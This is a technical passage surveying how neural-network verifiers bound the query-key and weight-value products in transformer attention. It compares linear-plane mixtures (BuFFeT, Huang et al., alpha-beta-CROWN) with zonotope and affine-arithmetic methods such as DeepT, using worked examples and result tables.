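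Verifiers already have a standard linear lower bound for a ReLU. For any slope α between 0 and 1, ReLU(z) ≥ αz. Putting this into the first formula gives

min(U1, U2) ≤ U1 − α(U1 − U2) = (1 − α)U1 + αU2

which is the mixture again. The ReLU adds no new planes. It turns the choice of a mixture into the choice of a slope, for which verifiers of ordinary ReLU networks have several methods. Liu and colleagues adapt two of these.

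The simpler version, r-BuFFeT, uses a rule from DeepPoly, a verifier for feed-forward networks. Suppose a ReLU's input ranges over [l, u], with l < 0 < u. The usual upper line joins the points (l, 0) and (u, u). The area between it and the lower line is u(u + |l|)/2 if the lower line has slope 0 and |l|(u + |l|)/2 if it has slope 1. The rule chooses the slope that gives the smaller area, which is 0 if |l| > u and 1 if u > |l|.

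The other version, o-BuFFeT, adjusts all the α values together to raise the verifier's lower bound on the final margin. It minimises the smooth loss log(1 + exp(−margin)), which falls as the margin rises. Automatic differentiation, the technique used to train networks, gives the derivative with respect to each α, and Adam, a standard gradient-based optimiser, updates the values. The search stops as soon as the margin bound is positive. Each step takes about as much computation as one pass of the baseline. Shi and colleagues had rejected a separate search for every product as too slow, but here one pass supplies the gradients for all the products at once.

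### A tie in the printed rule

The rule in r-BuFFeT needs the range of the ReLU's input. In the rescaled coordinates, the two inputs are

U1 − U2 = ΔxΔy·(u − v) and L2 − L1 = ΔxΔy·(u + v − 1)

Liu and colleagues give a formula for the range of U1 − U2 in terms of the upper and lower bounds of the query and key coordinates. If these bounds are the ends of the operand box, u and v both run from 0 to 1, and the range of either input is [−ΔxΔy, ΔxΔy]. The lower and upper bounds of this range have equal magnitude for every product, so the two areas are equal and the rule gives no basis for choosing between the slopes.

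The printed rule doesn't cover ties. For ordinary ReLU activations, the paper's appendix describes a variant that uses slope 0 if the negative part of the range is larger and slope 1 otherwise. If applied here, this variant would select U2 and L2 for every product, which is as rigid as the baseline and, for query-key products, just as arbitrary by the sign argument above.

Intervals that account for how q and k depend on the input could break the tie. Suppose, as in an earlier example, that q = 1 + 2t and that k lies between 0.8 + 0.8t and 1 + t. Then U1 − U2 = 2q − 4k + 2, which has the range [−8, 8] over the box. Substituting the linear bounds places it between 0 and 0.8 + 0.8t, and therefore within [0, 1.6]. U2 is then never above U1, and the rule correctly selects U2. The tie remains in the first layer, where queries and keys are exact linear functions of the perturbed word. There, U1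 − U2 is zero at the centre of the box, so even this calculation gives a symmetric range.

The paper uses different notation for the bounds in the planes and those in the range formula, but it defines both as the bounds of the same coordinates, and the appendices mention no other intervals. The reported radii differ from the baseline's, so the program must use slopes other than 0 for at least some products. It is unclear whether the cause is tighter intervals, a tie-breaking convention or rounding errors. This uncertainty affects only how r-BuFFeT chooses between the planes. The bounds are sound for every α between 0 and 1, and o-BuFFeT does not use the rule.

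### What BuFFeT gained

Liu and colleagues tested both versions on ten models, five each for SST and Yelp. In each set, four models were transformers with one, two, three or six layers, eight attention heads and a hidden size of 512, and their layer normalisation did not divide by the standard deviation. The fifth was TinyBERT, a compact pre-trained language model with four layers and twelve heads. Each model had 140 verification tasks, 1,400 in all. Each task allowed one word vector to move within an ℓ1 ball, and a binary search found the largest certified radius.

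With one layer, both versions matched the baseline on SST and were slightly better on Yelp. The gains grew with depth. With six layers, the rule's best radius was about 1.8 times the baseline's, and the optimised version's was about 3.6 times. On TinyBERT, the largest gain was about 2.7 times. These figures come from the most favourable tasks. The paper shows the other results in scatter plots and box plots and gives no average gain.

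The choice of α matters less in a one-layer model, because when one word is perturbed, the planes are already exact for every score in a head except that word's score with itself. In deeper models, a tighter bound in one layer also narrows the operand boxes of the next, so the benefit can accumulate.

The rule adds little to the running time, while the optimisation makes it 33.5 to 96.9 times as long. The table shows the average time per task in seconds.

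| Model | SST baseline | SST rule | SST optimised | Yelp baseline | Yelp rule | Yelp optimised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 layer | 0.06 | 0.09 | 5.77 | 0.08 | 0.13 | 2.68 |
| 2 layers | 0.17 | 0.26 | 14.70 | 0.17 | 0.23 | 12.97 |
| 3 layers | 1.05 | 1.76 | 101.72 | 0.92 | 1.26 | 77.61 |
| 6 layers | 11.38 | 12.57 | 973.50 | 8.05 | 9.43 | 673.42 |
| TinyBERT | 4.30 | 5.27 | 281.07 | 2.29 | 3.34 | 175.38 |

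For six layers on SST, this means about 16 minutes instead of 11 seconds. The ratio doesn't grow steadily with depth, so the number of optimisation steps seems to stay roughly constant.

The rule certified smaller radii than the baseline on a few tasks, including some with the six-layer Yelp model and with TinyBERT on both datasets. Liu and colleagues consider this normal for a heuristic based only on areas. The optimised version did worse than the baseline on only one task, with the three-layer Yelp model. Setting α = 0 everywhere reproduces the baseline, so a perfect search would never do worse, but gradient descent can stop at a poor solution.

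The starting point makes this more likely. In one Yelp problem that Liu and colleagues traced, the search began from random values of α and needed about 100 steps to prove a radius that the baseline proves in one pass. It overtook the baseline's margin after about 600 steps. In another problem, the baseline failed and the search found a proof after about 800 steps. They suggest that future work start from the baseline's values. In auto_LiRPA, the software library that Xu and colleagues built for linear bound propagation, the optimiser by default keeps the bounds from its best iteration, not its last, according to the library's *Bound Options*. A search that starts at α = 0 and keeps its best result cannot end below the baseline at a given radius.

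The gains were more modest in a small additional experiment, in which Liu and colleagues fixed the perturbation radius for the three-layer SST model, started from α = 0 and ran 100 steps. This improved the lower bound on the margin by 0.46% on average. A tighter softmax relaxation from earlier work improved it by 1.18%, and the two together improved it by 1.61%. The combined gain is almost the sum of the separate gains, as one would expect if the methods reduce different errors. But on this model, refining the products helped less than half as much as refining the softmax. A small change in margin can mean a larger change in radius, so these percentages aren't directly comparable with the ratios above.

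### The same mixtures four months earlier

Huang and colleagues had published the same family of mixtures in January 2026, at the AAAI conference, and had also optimised them by gradient descent. They compared them with a second family. For this they constructed a concave quadratic function that lies above xy,

xy − (ry/2rx)(x − xc)² − (rx/2ry)(y − yc)² + rx·ry

where (xc, yc) is the centre of the box. Any tangent plane of a concave function lies above it, so every tangent plane is also a sound upper plane for xy. A convex quadratic function provides the lower planes. The tangent point takes the place of α as the quantity to optimise.

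The four-corner argument implies that these tangent planes cannot improve on the mixtures over the box. A direct calculation shows that each mixture Uα has a parallel tangent plane lying (1 − 2α)²·rx·ry/2 above it, so the two coincide only at α = 1/2. In the running example, the tangent plane parallel to 2x − y + 2 is 2x − y + 3.

Huang and colleagues tested both families against the 2020 baseline on models with one to three layers, four heads and a hidden size of 256. They used 60 sentence-and-position pairs for Yelp and 50 for SST. The average certified ℓ1 radii were as follows.

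| Model | Baseline | Tangent planes | Mixtures | Gain from mixtures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp, 1 layer | 1.1559 | 1.2294 | 1.2751 | 10.3% |
| Yelp, 2 layers | 1.0807 | 1.0779 | 1.1408 | 5.6% |
| Yelp, 3 layers | 0.6528 | 0.6836 | 0.7148 | 9.5% |
| SST, 1 layer | 2.8586 | 2.6208 | 2.8683 | 0.3% |
| SST, 2 layers | 2.0560 | 2.0942 | 2.1242 | 3.3% |
| SST, 3 layers | 1.5051 | 1.5246 | 1.5540 | 3.2% |

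The mixtures had the largest average radius in every row, and also for the ℓ2 and ℓ∞ norms. But the tangent planes gave the best radius on some individual tasks, including 20 of the 60 for the one-layer Yelp model in the ℓ2 norm. This is probably because the search over tangent planes started at the centre of the box, which corresponds to α = 1/2, while the search over mixtures started close to α = 0.

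These averages are probably a better guide to the typical benefit than BuFFeT's largest ratios, at least for models with up to three layers. The ratio of 3.6 is consistent with them, since it comes from a single task on a six-layer model. When Huang and colleagues measured the width of the intervals after each set of products in a three-layer model, they also found that the advantage grows with depth. With three layers, their methods took up to 100 seconds to check one radius, while the baseline took up to 21 seconds.

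### Product planes in auto_LiRPA and α,β-CROWN

The idea is older than either paper. α,β-CROWN, a general-purpose verifier built on auto_LiRPA, had long optimised the slopes of ReLU bounds. *Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities* (Shi, Jin and colleagues, May 2024) extended this to products. An appendix describes how to interpolate between the two pairs of planes from the 2020 work, with separate weights for the upper and lower planes. Shi, Jin and colleagues write there that α,β-CROWN did not originally support optimised bounds for multiplication. They give the same motive as the later papers, that the 2020 planes are optimal for one operation but not for the final bound.

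The software may have had the feature earlier. The general framework dates from September 2023, according to a copy of the library's release notes, Ecosyste.ms' *auto_LiRPA*. That copy lists optimised bounds for sine, cosine and GeLU but doesn't mention multiplication, and neither does the corresponding entry in an older copy from auto_LiRPA. The method therefore dates from May 2024 at the latest, and the code plausibly from September 2023.

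The feature is easy to overlook. The tutorial *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) lists all four planes for a product but, as an example, uses one lower and one upper plane without mixing them. Huang and colleagues don't cite the 2024 paper. Liu and colleagues cite it only for branch-and-bound, which splits intervals into smaller cases, and they don't cite Huang and colleagues. Mixing planes and optimising the mixtures by gradient were not new in 2026. BuFFeT contributes the derivation through a ReLU, the rule in whichever form the code applies it, and tests on six-layer models and TinyBERT.

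The 2020 verifier is a fair control for measuring how much choosing α helps, because Liu and colleagues built BuFFeT on its code and changed only how it bounds the products. But it poorly represents the state of the art in 2026. Neither 2026 paper compares its radii with those of α,β-CROWN, which can optimise the same mixtures along with the bounds of other operations.

The 2024 experiments suggest that optimised bounds alone verify few hard cases. Shi, Jin and colleagues tested four small vision transformers, which classify images, and kept only the 300 test cases that unoptimised CROWN could not verify and an attack could not break. α,β-CROWN verified 22 of them without splitting any intervals. This count doesn't separate the product planes from the other optimised bounds, so α's contribution to those 22 proofs is unknown.

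## Multiplying zonotopes with an added noise symbol

A zonotope verifier multiplies two quantities by a fixed rule, with no α to choose. The rule is older than neural network verification. In its simplest form, it bounds the product above and below by the two equal mixtures.

### Affine forms and their product

The rule comes from affine arithmetic. De Figueiredo and Stolfi's *Affine Arithmetic* (2002) dates the method to 1993. Comba and Stolfi proposed it that year in *Affine Arithmetic and its Applications to Computer Graphics* for tasks such as ray tracing, where interval arithmetic gave ranges too wide to be useful. An affine form expresses one coordinate of a zonotope in terms of its noise symbols. *A Logical Product Approach to Zonotope Intersection* (2010) uses tuples of such forms to analyse programs. In 2018, Singh, Gehr and colleagues presented the verifier DeepZ in *Fast and Effective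 Robustness Certification*. DeepZ applies zonotopes to networks with ReLU, tanh and sigmoid activations, which all have a single input. DeepT, presented in *Fast and Precise Certification of Transformers*, extended the approach to attention. A bibliography on the website of Stolfi's university lists the DeepT paper as a use of affine arithmetic "that they call zonotope".

To multiply two affine forms, write

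x = xc + x₁ε₁ + … + x_mε_m and y = yc + y₁ε₁ + … + y_mε_m

and expand the product:

xy = xc·yc + Σ (xc·y_i + yc·x_i) ε_i + (Σ x_iε_i)(Σ y_iε_i)

The product of the centres becomes the new centre, and the linear terms keep their symbols. The residual product (x − xc)(y − yc) contains products of symbols, which an affine form cannot include. Its first factor lies in [−rx, rx], where rx = |x₁| + … + |x_m|, and its second lies in [−ry, ry], where ry is the same sum for y. The residual product therefore lies in [−rx·ry, rx·ry], and the verifier replaces it with rx·ry·ε_new, where ε_new is a symbol that occurs nowhere else.

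In the running example with independent factors, x = 1 + 2ε₁ and y = 1 + ε₂. The expansion is 1 + 2ε₁ + ε₂ + 2ε₁ε₂, and the verifier returns

xy = 1 + 2ε₁ + ε₂ + 2ε₃

This form ranges over [−4, 6], while interval multiplication gives the exact range, [−2, 6]. So for a single product of independent factors, the zonotope gives a wider range than plain intervals. Its advantage appears later in the network, where the terms 2ε₁ and ε₂ can cancel against other terms that depend on the same inputs.

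Halving every coefficient of both factors divides the coefficient of the new symbol by four. In *An Introduction to Affine Arithmetic*, Stolfi and de Figueiredo (2003) therefore describe the method's error over chains of smooth operations as generally quadratic in the width of the input intervals. Ataei notes that no one has established how fast the error shrinks with the perturbation for complete transformer verifiers, whether they use zonotopes or linear bounds.

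### The planes behind the noise symbol

Without the new symbol, the affine form of the product is the tangent plane at the centre of the operand box:

T = yc·x + xc·y − xc·yc

Setting the new symbol to 1 and to −1 gives the two planes T + rx·ry and T − rx·ry. To compare the upper one with the mixtures of the McCormick planes, take the average of U1 and U2:

½(U1 + U2) = ½(ly + uy)·x + ½(lx + ux)·y − ½(lx·uy + ux·ly)

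The coefficients of x and y are yc and xc. With lx = xc − rx, ux = xc + rx and the same for y, the constant becomes

−½[(xc − rx)(yc + ry) + (xc + rx)(yc − ry)] = −xc·yc + rx·ry

so the average is exactly T + rx·ry. The same calculation for L1 and L2 has the constant −½(lx·ly + ux·uy) = −xc·yc − rx·ry, which gives T − rx·ry. The plain zonotope product and the mixtures with α = 1/2 therefore enclose the same region. In the running example, this region is x + y − 1 ± 2.

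The two planes have to be parallel because an affine form for the product has one set of coefficients for the old symbols, and the new symbol only shifts the result up or down. Stolfi and de Figueiredo describe the enclosure as a prism with vertical walls and two parallel sloping bases. *RNN-Guard* (2023), a zonotope method for recurrent networks, also uses two planes to enclose the product of a sigmoid and a tanh. A CROWN-style verifier, by contrast, can combine any lower plane with any upper one. In the running example, the rule of Shi and colleagues selects the planes −y and 2x − y + 2, which have different slopes, so no affine form can represent the pair.

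If the planes must be parallel, no slopes give a thinner band on the box than those of T. For any slopes a and b, the sum of the error xy − ax − by at (lx, ly) and (ux, uy) exceeds its sum at the other two corners by ΔxΔy, because the linear terms cancel. The mean error over the first pair of corners therefore exceeds the mean over the second by ΔxΔy/2, so two parallel planes that enclose the product must be at least ΔxΔy/2 = 2·rx·ry apart, and the planes T ± rx·ry are exactly that far apart. A zonotope that used the slopes of U1 would need a band twice as thick, which is 2x − y − 2 ± 4 in the example.

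The two kinds of verifier still differ when they share the same planes, because the new symbol also records where an error came from. In the earlier example of y − 0.5y, with y between 0.8 + 0.8t and 1 + t, a forward pass of linear bounds gave a maximum of 1.2 and a backward pass gave 1. A zonotope can enclose y as 0.9 + 0.9t + 0.2ε₂. Then y − 0.5y = 0.45 + 0.45t + 0.1ε₂, which has a maximum of 1. The zonotope calculation also runs forwards, but half of the error in y cancels because both terms contain the same symbol ε₂.

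### What shared symbols buy

Now let both factors depend on one symbol, x = 1 + 2ε₁ and y = 1 + ε₁. The product is 1 + 3ε₁ + 2ε₁², and its true range is [−0.125, 6]. The plain rule puts the residual 2ε₁² in [−2, 2] and returns 1 + 3ε₁ + 2ε₂, with range [−4, 6]. But a square is never negative, so 2ε₁² lies in [0, 2]. Moving the centre up by 1 and halving the new coefficient gives

xy = 2 + 3ε₁ + ε₂

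with range [−2, 6]. If y = 1 − ε₁, the residual is −2ε₁², and the same step narrows the range from [−2, 4] to [−2, 2], where the true range is [−2, 1.125]. *Robustness analysis of finite precision implementations* (2013) uses this fact about squares to linearise (2 + ε₁)² as 4.5 + 4ε₁ + 0.5ε₃. It also describes how constraints between the symbols can tighten the residual further.

In terms of planes, the improvement keeps the slopes of T and changes only the offsets, from T ± 2 to T and T + 2. Different slopes would not help, whichever symbols the factors share. Reversing the sign of every symbol changes the sign of both factors of the residual Q, so Q stays the same. (Comba and Stolfi's paper prints Q(−ε) = −Q(ε), evidently a misprint.) Suppose a constant g plus some linear terms approximates Q with an error of at most δ. By this symmetry, g minus the same terms also has an error of at most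 δ, and so does the average of the two, which is g alone. So the best affine approximation of Q is a constant. If Q ranges over [a, b], Comba and Stolfi add (a + b)/2 to the centre and give the new symbol the coefficient (b − a)/2.

They illustrate the plain rule with

(10 + 2ε₁ + ε₂)(10 − 2ε₁ + ε₃) = 100 + 10ε₂ + 10ε₃ + Q

where Q = (2ε₁ + ε₂)(−2ε₁ + ε₃). The plain bound on Q is [−9, 9]. A tighter bound follows from multiplying out, Q = −4ε₁² + 2ε₁ε₃ − 2ε₁ε₂ + ε₂ε₃, and bounding each term separately, with the square in [0, 1] and the other products in [−1, 1]. The exact range is tighter still.

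| Method | Range of Q | Range of the product |
|---|---|---|
| Interval multiplication | not used | [49, 169] |
| Affine form, plain bound | [−9, 9] | [71, 129] |
| Affine form, term by term | [−9, 5] | [71, 125] |
| Affine form, exact range of Q | [−9, 1] | [71, 121] |
| True range | [−9, 1] | [77, 121] |

The product never falls below 77, its value at ε₁ = 1 and ε₂ = ε₃ = −1, although Comba and Stolfi give its true range as [71, 121]. Reaching 71 would require both ε₂ = ε₃ = −1 and Q = −9, but Q = −9 requires ε₂ and ε₃ to have opposite signs. The affine form allows both conditions at once because its new symbol is independent of the old ones, even though the error it represents is a function of them.

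The plain bound can be four times as wide as the exact range of Q, although they also state that it can be up to twice as wide. For (ε₁ + ε₂)(ε₁ − ε₂) = ε₁² − ε₂², the exact range is [−1, 1] and the plain bound is [−4, 4].

Comba and Stolfi say that finding the exact range of the residual product takes on the order of m log m steps for m symbols, but they doubted that the gain was worth the trouble and left out the algorithm. One possible algorithm uses the polygon formed by the possible pairs (x, y), which has at most 2m sides, one pair of parallel sides for each symbol. The residual product is a saddle, so its extremes lie on the boundary of the polygon. Sorting the symbols by slope gives the sides in order, and the residual along each side is a quadratic in one variable, whose extremes are easy to find. Skalna and Hladík, among others, later worked on multiplication with the smallest possible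 error.

The residual of an attention score is a sum of 64 products instead of one, so the two-dimensional polygon no longer describes the problem. Finding the exact range of a general quadratic function over a box is NP-hard, and a transformer verifier therefore has to estimate the residual's range.

### Multi-norm zonotopes in DeepT

Bonaert, Dimitrov, Baader and Vechev presented DeepT at the programming-languages conference PLDI in 2021. Its multi-norm zonotope has two kinds of noise symbol. A vector of N quantities has the form

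v = c + Aφ + Bε, with ‖φ‖_p ≤ 1 and every ε_j in [−1, 1]

The symbols in φ describe an ℓ1 or ℓ2 perturbation of the input and share a bound on their norm. The ordinary symbols in ε describe ℓ∞ perturbations and the errors of earlier approximations. If an adversary can move a word vector by a Euclidean distance of up to 0.1, coordinate h of the vector is its original value plus 0.1φ_h, and there are no ordinary symbols yet.

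Writing A_h and B_h for the rows that belong to coordinate h, its range is

c_h ± (‖A_h‖_q + ‖B_h‖_1), with 1/p + 1/q = 1

The norm q is the dual norm that linear bound propagation uses to concretise a bound. For example, 1 + 3φ₁ + 4φ₂ with p = 2 ranges over 1 ± 5, because √(3² + 4²) = 5. If the symbols ranged independently over [−1, 1], the range would be 1 ± 7. The difference grows with the number of coordinates. For a sum of 256 symbols with coefficients of 1, the ℓ2 constraint gives ±16 and independent symbols give ±256. A classical zonotope that enclosed the ball in a box could therefore produce bounds 16 times as wide in the first linear layer.

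Linear layers act on c, A and B and remain exact. For a query q = c + Aφ + Bε and a key k = c′ + A′φ + B′ε, the dot product is

q·k = c·c′ + (cᵀA′ + c′ᵀA)φ + (cᵀB′ + c′ᵀB)ε + (Aφ + Bε)·(A′φ + B′ε)

This is the multiplication rule of affine arithmetic, applied to a sum of N products at once. The last term sums the residual products of all N coordinates. DeepT bounds it by an interval [a, b], adds the midpoint to the centre, and represents the rest by one new ordinary symbol with coefficient (b − a)/2. The fast and precise variants of DeepT differ in how they find a and b.

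### The fast and precise bounds

The fast variant relies on dual norms. The residual splits into four parts, one for each way of taking φ or ε from the query and φ or ε from the key. Each part has the form (Vξ)·(Wη), where ξ and η are vectors of symbols whose norms are at most 1, and q₁ and q₂ are the corresponding dual norms. One application of the dual norm bounds each coordinate of Wη:

|W_h η| ≤ w_h = ‖W_h‖_{q₂}

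A second application removes ξ. For each symbol ξ_j, the verifier adds up |V_hj|·w_h over the N coordinates, collects these sums in a vector s, and obtains

|(Vξ)·(Wη)| ≤ ‖s‖_{q₁}

The number of operations is proportional to N times the number of symbols. If both ξ and η consist of ordinary symbols, then q₁ = q₂ = 1 and the bound is the sum over all coordinates of the product of the two half-widths. In this case, the fast variant has the same residual as the plain rule applied to each coordinate separately.

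The precise variant expands the part that contains only ordinary symbols into products of pairs. The coefficient of ε_iε_j is m_ij = Σ_h V_hi·W_hj, summed over the coordinates with signs intact. Squares lie in [0, 1] and the other products in [−1, 1], so

Σ_i min(m_ii, 0) − Σ_{i≠j} |m_ij| ≤ (Vε)·(Wε) ≤ Σ_i max(m_ii, 0) + Σ_{i≠j} |m_ij|

Since ε_iε_j and ε_jε_i are the same product, adding their coefficients before taking absolute values tightens the bound further. For (ε₁ + ε₂)(ε₁ − ε₂), this narrows it from [−3, 3] to the exact range, [−1, 1].

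The sum (1 + 2t)(1 + t) + (1 − 2t)(1 + t), which appeared earlier as a miniature attention score, shows how much the fast and precise variants can differ. It equals 2 + 2t and has range [0, 4]. The half-widths are 2 and 1 in both products, so the fast variant estimates the residual as ±4 and returns the range [−4, 8]. The planes of Shi and colleagues gave the same range. In the precise variant, the coefficient of t² is 2·1 + (−2)·1 = 0, so the residual is zero and the result is exactly 2 + 2t.

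For a single dot product, the precise interval always lies inside the fast one. The absolute value of m_ij is at most Σ_h |V_hi|·|W_hj|, and summing these limits over all pairs of symbols gives the fast bound. The non-negativity of squares can only narrow the interval further, and it helps only if the query and the key share symbols. Coordinates can cancel even if they share none. For example, for the query (ε₁, ε₁) and the key (ε₂, −ε₂), the precise variant gives a residual of exactly 0, while the fast one gives ±2. If the query and the key share no symbols and N = 1, neither effect is possible and the two variants agree.

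The number of multiplications in the precise variant is proportional to the number of coordinates, N, times the square of the number of ordinary symbols. With 64 coordinates and 5,000 symbols, the fast bound takes about 640,000 multiplications for one score, and the precise bound takes 1.6 billion. A head in which 32 tokens attend to one another has 1,024 scores, and each needs its own bound.

Where the precise bound can help depends on the kind of perturbation. For ℓ∞ perturbations, every symbol is ordinary, and the precise bound can improve the bounds on the scores from the first layer on. For ℓ1 and ℓ2 perturbations, the first layer's queries and keys contain only φ symbols, unless an earlier nonlinear operation has added others. The two variants then treat these scores alike and differ only once approximation errors enter both factors.

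### How symbols accumulate

Each entry of a matrix product adds one noise symbol. For 32 tokens and vectors of length 64, the score matrix of one head adds 32 × 32 = 1,024 symbols, and the product of weights and values adds another 32 × 64 = 2,048. Multiplying the coordinates one at a time and giving each product its own symbol would add 131,072 symbols across the two matrix products. With twelve heads, as in GPT-2 small, the two matrix products in one layer add 36,864 symbols. The softmax and the activation functions outside attention add more.

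The verifier must then store a coefficient for every combination of value and symbol. For 32 tokens with 768 coordinates each at the end of a GPT-2 layer, 36,864 symbols require about 906 million coefficients, or 3.6 gigabytes at four bytes each. The next layer would add as many symbols again. Linear bounds written directly in terms of the perturbed words don't have this problem, because the number of input coordinates is fixed.

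DeepT limits the number of noise symbols by merging ordinary symbols between layers. It scores each ordinary symbol by the sum of the absolute values of its coefficients over all coordinates and keeps those with the highest scores. In each coordinate, one new symbol replaces the rest, and its coefficient is the sum of the absolute values of their coefficients. This is sound because it encloses the merged part of the zonotope in a box. DeepT leaves the φ symbols unchanged.

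Take

x = 1 + 2ε₁ + 0.1ε₂ + 0.2ε₃ and y = 1 + ε₁ + 0.1ε₂ − 0.1ε₃

and keep only ε₁. The reduced forms are x = 1 + 2ε₁ + 0.3ε₄ and y = 1 + ε₁ + 0.2ε₅. The ranges of x and y do not change. But x − 2y was −1 − 0.1ε₂ + 0.4ε₃, with a half-width of 0.5, and has become −1 + 0.3ε₄ − 0.4ε₅, with a half-width of 0.7. The dependence through ε₁ still cancels, and the dependence through the merged symbols is lost.

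For small perturbations, the scoring tends to choose the right symbols to merge. If the perturbation shrinks by a factor of ten, the linear terms that come from the input also shrink by a factor of ten, but the residuals of products shrink by a factor of a hundred. Near the certified radius, where perturbations are as large as the verifier can handle, the residual symbols may be as large as the others. The merged zonotope also needs one new symbol per coordinate, or 24,576 for the GPT-2 layer, so merging does more to stop the number of symbols from growing between layers than to reduce it.

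### DeepT against the planes of 2020

Bonaert and colleagues report that DeepT scales well and can certify average radii 28 times larger than CROWN-BaF, the previous state of the art for transformers. This ratio can't apply to shallow models like those Shi and colleagues tested with simplified layer normalisation. When one word was perturbed in the ℓ2 norm, the upper limits from the vocabulary search were at most about 15 times the certified radii, so no sound verifier could have made those averages 28 times larger. The gain must come from models on which the 2020 planes left far more room for improvement, probably deeper ones, because CROWN-BaF's radii fell steeply with each added layer.

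The planes for the individual products are also unlikely to account for much of the gain. Replacing U1 and L1 by the equal mixtures leaves the average gap unchanged and halves the worst one. Huang and colleagues searched over all the mixtures within the 2020 framework, including α = 1/2 for every product, and gained at most about 10% in average ℓ1 radius on models with up to three layers. BuFFeT's best single result with six layers was an improvement by a factor of 3.6. These searches can miss the best values, and none covers twelve or more layers, but a factor of 28 is far larger than any gain they found.

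The two verifiers differ in several other ways that could explain the rest. DeepT adds up the residuals of a whole dot product before it introduces a noise symbol. Its errors keep their symbols through later layers, where they can cancel, while CROWN-BaF propagates separate upper and lower bounds forwards inside attention. DeepT also treats the softmax differently. Separating these effects would require testing a version of DeepT with only the dot-product rule replaced.

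DeepT's second main result concerns attacks that can replace every word of a sentence with a synonym. If each of 20 words has two synonyms, there are 3²⁰, or about 3.5 billion, possible sentences. A verifier can enclose the vectors of each word and its synonyms in a box and propagate all the boxes together. Bonaert and colleagues certified a high proportion of long sentences this way and estimate that checking the combinations one by one would take 100 to 1,000 times as long. Zonotopes suit this setting better than CROWN-BaF does, because the setting uses only ordinary noise symbols and because CROWN-BaF's forward pass inside attention saves time only when the adversary changes few words.

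### Constrained zonotopes

A zonotope is always symmetric about its centre, and so it has to include points that no input can reach. Winninger, Urban and Wei, in *Scaling Hybrid Constrained Zonotopes with Optimisation* (2025), propose a dot product for a more flexible set. A hybrid constrained zonotope adds binary symbols, which are either −1 or 1, and linear equations that the symbols must satisfy. It can represent sets that are not convex, including the exact graph of a ReLU. (*Quadratic Zonotopes*, from 2014, takes another route and keeps products of two symbols as terms of their own.)

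The difficulty is concretisation. Finding the exact range of a coordinate now means solving an optimisation problem with binary variables, which can take exponential time. Winninger and colleagues use Lagrangian duality instead, which moves the equations into the objective and gives each one a multiplier. Consider x = 3ε₁ with the equation ε₁ + (2/3)ε₂ = 1/3. Because ε₂ lies in [−1, 1], ε₁ lies in [−1/3, 1], and x lies in [−1, 3]. For any multiplier λ, the dual lower bound on x is

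λ/3 − |3 − λ| − (2/3)|λ|

Setting λ = 0 drops the equation and gives a bound of −3, while λ = 3 gives the exact value, −1. Every λ gives a sound bound, so the verifier can search for a good λ with gradient methods and stop at any time.

Their dot product again consists of the product of the centres, the linear terms and an interval for the residual. To express an interval that need not be symmetric, they add four continuous symbols and two equations per dot product. They take the ends of the interval from the lower bounds l, l′ and the upper bounds u, u′ of the two vectors, whose centres are c and c′:

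residual between −(l − c)·(l′ − c′) and (u − c)·(u′ − c′)

When the bounds are symmetric about the centres, the formula gives the interval ± the sum of rx·ry over the coordinates. Otherwise, it can fail. Let x and y be two independent quantities like the one above, with centre 0 and range [−1, 3]. The residual is then xy itself, and the formula bounds it between −1 and 9. But x = −1 and y = 3 give −3, which is outside that range. The published proof substitutes the lower bound of one factor regardless of the sign of the other. Taking the smallest and largest of the four corner products in each coordinate, as interval multiplication does, would make the rule sound with little extra computation.

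The rule also lists the symbols of the two factors separately, even when they are the same, so it loses the dependence between the factors that ordinary zonotopes preserve. For x = 1 + 2ε₁ and y = 1 − ε₁, affine arithmetic combines the linear terms of the product into ε₁ and returns [−2, 4] with the plain residual bound. Treating the symbol in y as a new one, ε₂, gives the linear terms 2ε₁ − ε₂ and the range [−4, 6]. In attention, this loss would affect every score because all queries and keys depend on the same perturbed words.

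Winninger and colleagues report no experiments on transformers. They warn that their relaxed concretisation may be too loose, particularly with about 1,000 symbols, when large multipliers inflate the bounds. Memory is also a problem because taking unions of sets makes the matrices grow exponentially. Storing them sparsely reduced the memory for 1,000 variables and 1,000 symbols from about 10 gigabytes to 300 megabytes.

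## The product of attention weights and values

The second product in attention multiplies a softmax weight by a value coordinate. The same planes and zonotope rule used for the query-key product also bound this one. Unlike queries and keys, the weights lie between 0 and 1 and sum to 1 for each query. The products are summed over tokens rather than over the coordinates of a head, so a longer text makes a longer sum. Both factors of a_j v_j can also depend on the same token, because moving token j changes its value v_j directly and its weight a_j through its key.

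If the adversary perturbs only one word, the product of weights and values is also more common in the first layer than the query-key product, counting only products of two varying quantities. In the scores, these occur only in the perturbed word's score with itself. In the output, the perturbed word's weight is multiplied by its value in every coordinate at every position, and both vary. A head with 32 tokens and vectors of length 64 therefore has 2,048 such products in the output and 64 in the scores.

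### From scores to weights

A verifier needs bounds on the weights before it can bound their products with the values. Shi and colleagues obtain them through a chain of simpler operations. They bound the exponential of each score between a chord and a tangent, add these bounds to get bounds on the sum, and bound the reciprocal of the sum with another chord and tangent. They then use the planes for products twice, first to multiply each exponential by the reciprocal, which gives the weight, and then to multiply the weight by the value. Computing the weights this way adds one product of two varying factors per weight, or 1,024 for a head with 32 tokens.

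The tangent below the exponential must stay positive, because the sum's reciprocal has no finite upper bound if the lower bound on the sum reaches zero. Shi and colleagues place the point of tangency at the middle of the score's interval or slightly less than 1 above its lower end, whichever is lower. With their suggested margin of 0.01, the second case applies to intervals wider than 1.98. At the lower end of such an interval, the tangent is only 2.7% of the exponential. If all the scores can reach their lower ends together, the upper bound on the reciprocal is about 37 times its true maximum.

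They split the division in two because a plane below x/y is harder to check than a plane below xy, for which the four corners of the box are enough. A quotient with x fixed and positive is a convex function of y, so a line can lie below it at both ends of an edge and still cross it in between. On the edge x = 1, for example, the line 1.5 − 0.5y equals 1/y at y = 1 and y = 2, but at y = 1.5 it gives 0.75, which is above 0.67. (Shi and colleagues print an example in which the smallest gap supposedly lies in the middle of the box. With their numbers, the gap is smaller at a corner.)

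Splitting the division ignores a dependence, because the numerator e_j is also a term in the denominator. Take two tokens whose exponentials e₁ and e₂ both range over [1, 3]. The sum ranges over [2, 6] and its reciprocal over [1/6, 1/2], so the box for the product e₁ · (1/sum) includes the corner 3 · 1/2 = 1.5. That corner requires e₁ = 3 and a sum of 2, which cannot both hold. The first weight actually ranges from 1/(1 + 3) = 0.25 to 3/(3 + 1) = 0.75.

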